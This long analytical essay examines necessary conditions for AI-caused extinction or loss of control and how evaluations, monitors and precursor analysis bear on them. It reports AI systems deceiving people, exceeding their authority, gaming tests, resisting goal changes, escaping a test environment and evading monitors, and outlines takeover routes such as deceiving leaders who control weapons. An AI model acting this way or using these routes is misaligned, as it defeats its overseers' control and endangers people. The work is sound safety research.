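In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explains their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as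 extinction.

They examined three scenarios and reached a different conclusion about each.

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered pandemics.** They could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.
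- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** They judged that extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, which might disprove their hypothesis. It was unclear what AI would contribute.

From these scenarios they drew four requirements for an AI to cause extinction:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It gains control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
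3. It can persuade people to help it and hide what it is doing.
4. It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. In a fault tree, all four would then belong to every minimal cut set.

The first requirement is easy to challenge. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as finding extinction implausible unless "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That actor could be a person or group that gives the task to an AI that simply follows instructions. RAND could reply that the AI has then acquired the objective from its users. But in that case, a developer can't prevent the danger just by making sure that the AI has no murderous goals of its own.

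The second requirement can be met in several ways. In one of RAND's nuclear scenarios, the AI deceives the leaders who control the weapons, without controlling any itself. In the pandemic scenario, it could act through either human helpers or general-purpose robots. The requirement is therefore an OR gate, and the event above it is only that the AI has some way to affect the physical world.

The third requirement depends on how strong the AI's position is. An AI with enough robots would not need to persuade anyone, and one that nobody could stop would have no reason to hide.

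The fourth requirement is plausible for a pandemic. Power stations and data centres would probably shut down as their staff died, and the AI would still have to reach isolated survivors. But long-lived greenhouse gases would keep heating the planet after all the computers had stopped. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for the greenhouse gas scenario doesn't include operating without people.

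The RAND researchers also point out that the survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. If an AI caused a collapse and then stopped working, a volcanic eruption centuries later might kill the remaining people. Whether this counts as extinction caused by AI depends on the time period considered and on how the analyst words the top event.

### Routes that RAND left out

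The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The reply objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. To choose them, the researchers had to guess the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

The Observatory mainly objects that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

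The comparison has weaknesses. The Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and an AI might not have anything equivalent. Other countries also defeated the occupier and freed the Dutch within five years, but no outside power could rescue humanity from an AI that controlled the whole world. The example therefore supports the claim that a takeover may need few deaths, but offers little evidence about how an AI would achieve one or whether people could reverse it.

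One reader defended RAND in a comment on the Observatory's reply. The reader argued that the researchers had deliberately chosen a narrow question, that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a strategy RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as has happened in many genocides.

Independent work also supports the view that extinction would require demanding conditions. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* reviews the possible causes and concludes that all of them would require events that either have been very improbable historically or have no precedent.

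RAND's researchers examined only three scenarios, which isn't enough to show that four conditions are necessary. They would have had to consider every route, including combinations of methods. They acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone. The missing routes don't affect their finding that nuclear war alone would probably leave survivors. Nor would they have to examine every route to disprove the original hypothesis, because one successful scenario would be enough.

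### What a system needs to escape control

Bengio and colleagues consider loss of control rather than extinction. The first of their three factors for active loss of control is sufficient capabilities, but they report that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough, and at what level. They list seven candidates and describe the list as incomplete.

| Capability | A case in which an AI might escape control without it |
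|---|---|
| Acting autonomously on long plans | A person does the planning and directs the AI at each step |
| Deception | The AI acts openly, but too fast for anyone to respond |
| Theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) | The attack involves only computers |
| Situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances) | The AI spreads blindly, like a computer virus |
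| Evading oversight | Nobody is monitoring the AI |
| Persuasion | The AI already has all the access it needs |
| Copying and adapting itself | The AI runs a power grid, and switching it off would do as much damage as leaving it on |

The counterexamples in the right-hand column are illustrative, and some are more convincing than others. For example, an AI that spread without understanding its situation would probably be easier to remove than one that understood it. Still, the counterexamples show that an AI can often make up for a missing capability by using another one, getting human help or exploiting weak defences. The remaining condition is that the AI can overcome whatever people do to regain control. Testing the model alone could not establish this, because it also depends on people's defences.

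The second factor, a harmful propensity, doesn't require the AI to develop a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine control, perhaps out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Some users who become emotionally attached to AI systems may also want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons.

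The third factor, the deployment environment, covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Bengio and colleagues count both the access a system already has and the access it can gain. If only existing access counted, the condition would not be necessary, because models can gain access they were not given, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped from a test environment in July 2026. But including access a system can gain makes the condition harder to distinguish from capability, because a sufficiently skilled model might gain access from almost any starting point.

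### Conditions that people can set

For their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues looked for an agreed list of necessary capabilities and concluded that there wasn't one. Researchers disagree about which capabilities belong on the list and what each one consists of. For example, many include the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, but they dispute whether a system must be able to copy itself for this ability to be dangerous. No one knows the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, or how to account for several moderate capabilities that are dangerous together.

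Stix and colleagues avoid these disputes by recommending limits on three conditions that people can set: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context includes both the place and the task. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army has a very different deployment context from one that helps the same army choose targets. An affordance is something the system is technically able to use, such as a connection to a social media site. A permission is what the system may do with an affordance, such as read posts but not publish them. They advise granting only what the task requires.

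This advice holds even if the permissions aren't strictly necessary for every catastrophe. If a hospital's AI can read patient records but not delete them, one route to harm is harder, whatever capabilities the missing list would contain. But Stix and colleagues expect the limits to weaken over time. Companies and governments will want to use more capable systems for more valuable work, and a very capable system might persuade people to give it more access or get around the restrictions.

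Stix and colleagues also make their own claim of necessity, that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. They divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction", such as an unforeseen software error. But a system that obeys an instruction to ignore all later ones is out of control without having malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Because they mention misuse as one possible cause of a malfunction, they might count this case too, but the word would then cover a system that works exactly as its user intended.

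A malfunction can cause loss of control only in what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to bring it about. They expect that a society in this state would eventually face loss of control, because they think a malfunction is very likely to occur at some point.

But they also describe cases in which safeguards contain the AI, perhaps indefinitely. In a fault tree, the failure of those safeguards would be a third event under the AND gate. One could instead define vulnerability as a state in which the AI can defeat every safeguard. Vulnerability and a malfunction would then be sufficient, but a society with effective safeguards would not be vulnerable.

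### Whether anything has to seek power

The lists so far mostly concern an AI that acts against people, or a person who uses one to do so. They fit passive cases badly, such as the officials who stopped checking the AI that set their health budget. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their playbook because its effects are too uncertain.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the passive case into a route to existential catastrophe. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive and productive. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up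 about 70% of the economy.

Suppose that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost every task. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Companies replace workers and managers with AI, and those that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn less from work, so their spending has less influence on what the economy produces.
3. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of wages, and have less reason to listen to citizens.
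4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.
5. People lose the means to reverse the process.

People might remain rich at the end of this process while having no say in the future. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues point out that oppressive states and economies of the past still needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy run by AI could keep running without meeting those needs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could plausibly end in human extinction.

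No AI in this story has to seek power or deceive anyone, and each might do exactly what its owner wants. If the story is credible, an objective of causing extinction is not necessary for extinction. RAND's researchers ruled out unintended extinction partly because someone would have to hide large-scale heating of the planet from observers. That assumes the observers could still intervene, and in this story they no longer can. The story still meets RAND's second and fourth requirements, because AI controls the physical economy and can run it without people.

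Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the spread of AI to provoke political movements and major conflict, which could stop the process, reverse it or send it in a new direction.

Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance, arguing that it may fail because the pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, and those who hold back lose out to those who don't. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to think the scenario less likely, but a counterexample only has to be possible. The objection also identifies the failure of resistance as a condition that the scenario requires.

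### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which a series of smaller, connected disruptions crosses critical thresholds. In Kasirzadeh's example scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights together weaken society until it collapses irreversibly. Some of these harms come from people who misuse AI, and others from companies and governments that use it as intended.

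In such a case, collapse may not require any particular disruption. Suppose a society can withstand any three of these five disruptions but not four. The minimal cut sets are the five possible groups of four. Each disruption is missing from one of these groups, so none is necessary for collapse. Preventing any two disruptions would guarantee safety, but preventing only one would not. A realistic model would be more complicated, since economic instability might make manipulation easier and some disruptions would do more damage than others.

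Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of AI risk. She argues that the model would have to become more complicated to include accumulative mechanisms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a gradual pathway, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic needs. It classifies this pathway as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen outside AI companies, through decisions about how society uses AI and how people without jobs support themselves.

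### How the outcome changes the answer

The six conditions of ASI-PATH were necessary partly because its top event was so specific. The table applies the same test to three broader outcomes. "No" means that the outcome could occur without the condition, not that the condition is unimportant.

| Proposed condition | Extinction | Loss of control | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has a hostile or power-seeking goal | No. An obedient AI could carry out a person's plan. | No. People could hand over control. | No. A terrorist could use an obedient AI. |
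| Someone, human or AI, intends the outcome | No. AI could gradually outbid people for what they need to live. | No. Officials could become dependent without meaning to. | No. An AI could make a fatal error while running a power grid. |
| The AI hides what it is doing | No. People might be unable to stop an AI that acts openly. | No. People could hand over control to an AI that hides nothing. | No. An accident requires no concealment. |
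| The AI can operate without people | Only on some routes, such as hunting down survivors. | No. People might go on maintaining a system that they can't control. | No. The attackers could maintain it themselves. |
| AI affects something that people depend on | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a possible exception |
| People fail to stop or reverse the process in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any condition necessary for mass casualties is also necessary for extinction, because extinction involves mass casualties. But extinction can have further necessary conditions. For example, an AI that has to hunt down the last survivors needs abilities that it would not need to attack one city. RAND's strict definition of the outcome therefore made necessary conditions easier to find, but those conditions may not apply to lesser catastrophes. If a company showed that its model could not operate without people, that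 might reduce concern about some routes to extinction, but not about a cyberattack on hospitals.

Loss of control doesn't fit in this order. A terrorist group could kill many people with an AI it controls perfectly, and a population could lose control to AI and remain healthy and comfortable. A condition necessary for loss of control may therefore be unnecessary for mass casualties, and vice versa.

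The possible exception in the table comes from Jedlička's argument that the *expectation* of advanced AI could cause great disruption before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. For example, a government might attack a rival because it believes the rival is about to build an AI that can dominate the world. Millions could die even if the rival's project would never have worked. An analyst could count this as an AI catastrophe, but no dangerous capability would be necessary for it.

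### The conditions that remain

Apart from that exception, two conditions pass every test. The first is that AI affects something people depend on. This is nearly true by definition, and it also holds for much ordinary AI use, so it can't be used to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. The second is that people fail to stop or reverse the process in time. This is also partly true by definition, since harm that people easily stop would not usually count as catastrophic.

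Both conditions are too general to use as warning signs, but they can guide action once an analyst applies them to a particular system. At a port, the analyst would use the first to ask which cranes, gates and databases the AI can operate. The second would lead them to ask whether staff could disconnect the AI and work by hand, and how long that would take. The answers may reveal conditions that the port can remove and that are necessary for one pathway, though not for AI catastrophe in general.

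The second condition can also justify measures that work against several pathways. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help whether the threat came from an AI with its own goals, a person using AI, or a person acting without it.

These measures would do little about gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no weapon to remove and no outbreak to detect. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have and protecting it before it disappears. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

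## Measuring precursor conditions and arguing from their absence

An AI company can test whether its model has a capability that a particular pathway to catastrophe requires, but not whether society would stop the catastrophe in time. A negative result can support an inability argument like the one Google DeepMind made about scheming. Anthropic made one in February 2026 about new types of chemical and biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judges that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced group produce such a weapon. The report's summary of this danger lists only one current safeguard, which is continued monitoring of what the models can do.

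### The argument in full

Written out, an argument from inability has four premises.

1. The harm can't happen without condition X.
2. If the system had X, the tests would reveal it.
3. The tests don't reveal it.
4. The system won't gain X before the next assessment.

Therefore, the system can't cause the harm before the next assessment.

The argument from absence is logically valid, but a mistake in any premise can make its conclusion false. The claim that the harm requires X is easier to defend for one pathway than for AI catastrophe in general. It also has to specify a level, because capabilities come in degrees. "The attack requires hacking skill" may be true, but it doesn't help a developer whose model already has some. "The attack requires a model that can break into a well-defended network without help" is easier to test. But a model just below that level might still be dangerous if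 a skilled person filled the gaps.

A system can also gain X without any change to the model if someone connects it to better tools. In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code run faster. With new supporting software, the model made the code run 427 times faster, more than double the improvement under the standard set-up. A company that tested only the standard set-up would have seriously underestimated what the model could do.

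### What a negative result is worth

A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it held back on purpose. The value of a negative result therefore depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that the test detects the capability when the model has it.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has X. A test detects X 80% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the probability that the model has X is

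(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

If the sensitivity were only 50%, the answer would be about 18%. At 99% it would be 0.4%.

A negative result from a second test with 80% sensitivity would reduce the 8% to about 2% if the two tests miss X for unrelated reasons. If both miss it because the model recognises tests and holds back, the second result adds no evidence. This common-cause problem also affects safeguards.

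Developers can estimate how sensitive their methods are by building models with hidden flaws and checking whether the methods find them. In one exercise, Anthropic gave models odd behaviours, and an automated audit identified 7 of the 10. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for limited ability. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor found all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work, and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained those three to hide what they were doing, and both exercises used weaker models than Claude Opus 4.6, so the results provide less evidence about a capable model that is trying to conceal something.

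A model that scores low on a test may still be able to do what the test measures. The SHADE-Arena test required Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when its written reasoning was monitored. Anthropic concluded that a model this skilled with a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught.

The risk implied by an 18% success rate depends on how many successes the pathway requires. If attempts are independent, a plan that needs five successes in a row has a 0.18⁵ chance of working, or about 0.02%. If one success in five attempts is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if a failed attempt usually exposes the model and people then act on the discovery, but the 18% figure doesn't measure how often either happens.

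### Ruling out a tendency

A propensity is harder to rule out than a capability, because a model may do something rarely or only in circumstances that the testers didn't create. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models for power-seeking. Each model acted as a system administrator and did routine jobs, such as creating a user account. Taking extra access or resources could help with a job but was never necessary. In some versions of the test, the model's instructions included a warning that low test scores would lead to its termination.

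The experiment covered 2,800 tasks. AI judges examined the models' commands and stated reasoning for signs of power-seeking, and the researchers used human ratings to correct for the judges' errors. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model.

A result near zero means little if the judges can't recognise power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, in which they explicitly prompted models to seek power, and the judges detected it every time. This shows that the judges could recognise open power-seeking, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a model that was careful to hide it.

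The number of trials also limits the conclusion. If a model never seeks power in *n* independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Each model did roughly 400 tasks, which puts the limit at about 0.75%. A model with that rate would seek power about 7,500 times in a million similar tasks. The limit could be higher, because the models did ten tasks in each conversation and behaviour in one may have influenced the next. If each conversation counts as a single trial, there are only 40 trials per model, and the limit rises to about 7%.

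The researchers found other problems more pronounced than power-seeking, including models that gamed the tests and models that resisted changes to their goals. Evidence that one harmful tendency is rare doesn't show that a model is generally well behaved.

### From capabilities to thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks use precursor capabilities as thresholds. A developer names a capability that could contribute to severe harm, decides what evidence would show that a model has it, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that does. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, the major frameworks consistently include autonomy, hacking, and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

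Anthropic's framework sets the level of protection according to a model's capabilities. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4, which had weaker skills in biology and chemistry, was under the second level. Its safeguards included training to avoid harmful behaviour and a way for people to report vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 was under the third level, which adds filters that block dangerous requests in real time, checks on users who are exempt from the filters, and measures against model theft. A model that crosses a threshold may still be safe enough to release, but its developer can no longer rely on the model's lack of capability and has to show that the safeguards work.

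The evidence can become unclear before a model reaches a capability threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills that the tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. On the task of speeding up code, it scored 427, well above the 300 that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that improvements to the tools around the model could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company decided that the model was below the threshold for the fourth level of protection, but described its position as a "gray zone" and expected models to cross the threshold soon.

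METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It doubted the survey because its own research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The survey supports this objection, since the median estimate was that the model raised productivity by 100%, and a team could work twice as fast without replacing any of its researchers.

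On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 filing, which companies submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a sufficient acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

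The announcement is therefore not evidence that current models had already produced the acceleration. But an argument from inability has to hold until the next assessment, and a developer who expects the capability to arrive before then can't make that argument, even if every current test is negative. Acting on a forecast also leaves time to prepare safeguards. However, the forecast may be wrong, and outsiders can't repeat it as they could a test.

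Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models also began with the expectation that future models would come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research. In a February 2026 statement reproduced by NDTV, the company said it already knew this when it released the previous model and had committed to writing the reports for that reason.

### Evidence for eight properties

Uuk and colleagues examined how well published research supports the claim that AI systems have the properties associated with loss of control. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties, and three of the researchers rated each study for three kinds of validity.

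- **Construct validity:** Does the test measure deception, or something else, such as the model repeating a pattern from its training data?
- **Content validity:** Does it cover the important forms of deception, or only one?
- **External validity:** Would the result hold outside the experiment?

Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided when the raters disagreed. A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative", whatever the study found. Otherwise, the study's result made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" if most ratings were "caution", and "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" if most were "reasonable". The researchers then combined the studies of each property into an overall verdict, and considered how stricter or more lenient raters might have changed it.

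| Property | Studies | Strict | Main verdict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
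| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training is scored) | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some studies appear under more than one property. Replication is labeled "speculative" because its two studies disagree. One found that models could copy themselves in an experiment, while the other found that models fell short on the individual skills that replication requires.

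Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which means that some studies support the concern but have serious limitations. The grade doesn't measure how likely loss of control is, so a developer can't use it to argue that the risk is low. The sample probably favours alarming results, because the researchers chose studies partly for their influence and null results attract less attention. Even so, no property received a stronger positive grade.

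The review shows that good evidence of absence is rare. Only one study, on situational awareness, was strong enough to support a "highly implausible" rating. Other studies found contrary evidence, so the overall conclusion was weaker.

That conclusion may already be out of date, because all the systems in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier. *A Behavioural Framework* tested mostly newer models, which scored an average of 0.71 out of 1 for situational awareness. The results are not directly comparable, because its tests were different and required models to recognise their stage of development and whether anyone was monitoring them. But a safety argument that relied on the absence of situational awareness in 2025 would need new evidence now.

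### Multiplying three factors

*A Behavioural Framework* combines separate measurements into one score for loss of control. It divides misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking and deception. The researchers measured these with 29 tasks on 13 models. They averaged the aspects within each factor and multiplied the three results:

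score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the scores makes sense when all the conditions must be present, like events under an AND gate. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion, while another scores 0.5 for each. The products are 0.081 and 0.125, so the second model appears more dangerous. The averages are 0.63 and 0.5, which reverses the order. If a model can't do harm without evading its monitors, the product gives the more sensible ranking, because the first model would usually be caught.

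The product is not a probability, however. A motive score of 0.5 may mean that a model often flatters users or prefers AI-written text, not that it has a 50% chance of wanting to escape control. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, and nobody knows what score would correspond to a real loss of control.

Averaging *within* a factor can also hide a danger. Suppose there are five ways to evade monitoring and any one is enough. A model that always succeeds with one and never with the others has the same average success rate, 0.2, as a model that succeeds with each 20% of the time. The first model can always evade monitoring. If the second tries all five and the attempts are independent, at least one works 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

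To find out whether the score predicts behaviour, the researchers ran 400 longer test cases in simulated environments, using 20 variations of each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out the harmful action and the monitor, another AI model, missed it.

The overall score was better at identifying the models that failed often than at predicting the scenarios in which they would fail. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The score accounts for about 71% (0.84²) of the variation in those rates. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about 32%.

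With only thirteen models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95 if the models were independent draws from a larger population. Five belong to the same Qwen family, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The design of the experiment also makes some correlation likely. Each scenario combines one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion, and the researchers compared its failure rate with a score calculated from the same three aspects. A model fails only if it does the harmful thing and escapes notice, so failure requires capability and evasion by definition. In some scenarios, the instructions also encourage the harmful goal, so a model may fail because it follows instructions rather than because it has a motive of its own.

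The result was still not guaranteed, because the 29 tasks were separate from the 400 cases and models might have behaved quite differently in short tests and long assignments. The correlation is evidence that their behaviour was fairly consistent between the two. It is much weaker evidence that the score would predict a real loss of control, which might happen without all three factors. For example, an AI that acted openly but too fast for anyone to stop it would not count as a failure here.

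A tougher test would use scenarios written by people who didn't know the three factors. Researchers could also test whether each factor is necessary by removing one at a time and seeing whether failures stopped. They could compare the product of the factors with a simple average, or with capability alone, to see which predicts failures best.

### Means, motive and opportunity

*A Behavioural Framework* cites two risk reports from early 2026, by Anthropic and METR, as framing the danger similarly, in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic's February report covers its own models, particularly Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March.

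On means, Anthropic found that its model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but was not fully reliable. Anthropic thought the model was too weak at long-term planning and hidden reasoning to carry out an ambitious sabotage plan under monitoring. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

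The evidence on motive was mixed. Anthropic was confident, though not certain, that its model had no dangerous goal that it pursued consistently across situations. The company allowed for rare misbehaviour in situations it had not tested. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

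Opportunity was partly present. Anthropic used its model heavily for research and security, sometimes without a human operator, but restricted its access and monitored its work. METR found that companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately. METR therefore expected current models to find evading monitors very hard, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems.

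METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The means were therefore plausibly present if the top event is a brief escape, but not if it is an escape that people couldn't reverse. METR expected its second conclusion to become less secure within months.

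### After the capability arrives

Once a model has the capability, the developer has to argue that some other necessary part of the pathway is missing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes such a case. Tests before release showed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic started a joint project to secure critical software and delayed general release until it had stronger safeguards. It then restricted who could use the capability and for what, by releasing Fable 5, which is the same model with filters that block more requests, and keeping Mythos 5 for invited users.

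An argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards needs more maintenance than an argument that it is incapable of causing the harm. If monitoring fails for a day, a model that can't plan an attack is still safe from that pathway, but a capable model might not be. Security against theft also becomes essential, because a thief could run the model without its filters. Gaps in monitoring weaken the argument too, and according to the blog post, Anthropic's monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers.

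A developer can also try to reduce a model's harmful tendencies. *A Behavioural Framework* gave one model extra training on the three aspects of motive where it scored worst. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, with almost no loss of general ability. Also telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate to 22%, which still left more than two thirds of the original failures. The paper did not try to remove the dangerous capabilities, because that would have made the model less useful.

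An argument that a model lacks dangerous goals can also depend on the model's inability to hide them. In its argument about sabotage risk, Anthropic claimed that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. The test results are good evidence only if the model can't hide its goals. If a later model becomes good at concealment, Anthropic can no longer make the third claim, and finding no dangerous goals in tests will be much weaker evidence that the model has none.

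METR (2026) also reviewed this case and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about common failures but weaker evidence about rare ones, and Anthropic itself warns that experience with one model can't establish the safety of all later ones.

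Anthropic's later analysis is more like a fault tree with many branches. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it divides the expected harm from misaligned models among eight pathways and a remainder for any other pathways the company has missed. It also separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately creates. To add up these risks, the company has to estimate how likely each pathway is and how much harm it would cause. It would not need these estimates for a pathway its models could not complete.

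## Precursor events and what a near miss shows

Estimating how likely each pathway is, as Anthropic does, requires evidence from outside the laboratory, and precursor events can provide some. The NRC has studied such events at American reactors since 1979 and assigns each one a number.

### How the NRC scores an incident

In 1978 the Lewis review recommended that analysts study precursors as they occurred. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island suffered core damage, meaning that its fuel overheated and began to melt. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer, when people urgently wanted to know how close other reactors had come to the same outcome (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

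The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process.

1. Plant operators report failures to the NRC. The law requires this, and inspectors stationed at every plant would notice an omission.
2. The Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports for signs of danger, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. It has fully reviewed about 100 to 200 a year recently, and about 85% of all reports drop out.
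3. An analyst examines the rest and discards more of them, for instance when a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions still shows little risk.
4. For each remaining event, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that plant to match what happened, and calculates the probability that core damage would have followed.
5. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

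The model in step 4 consists of event trees and fault trees. The analyst treats the failures that happened as facts and assigns probabilities to everything else. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes one refinement, in which the analyst assigns a failed part the probability that staff could not have restored it in time. This probability may be less than 1.

The fault tree for an AI attack on hospitals and ports, which gave the disaster a probability of about 0.001, illustrates this step. Suppose the company learns that a capable, misaligned model began an attack, that detection failed and that the emergency shutdown worked. The analyst sets C, M and D to 1 but keeps S at its usual 0.1, because the shutdown could have failed even though it worked this time. Given this event, the probability of disaster is about 0.1, a hundred times the original figure.

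The NRC uses two kinds of calculation. If something happened that could start an accident, such as a sudden reactor shutdown, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but no such event happened in that time, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For example, if a broken generator raises the rate of core damage by 0.0001 a year and stays broken for three months, the probability rises by 0.000025.

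An event is a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. For events that could start an accident, the threshold is higher at some plants, so that routine shutdowns don't qualify. A result of at least 10⁻³ makes the event a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

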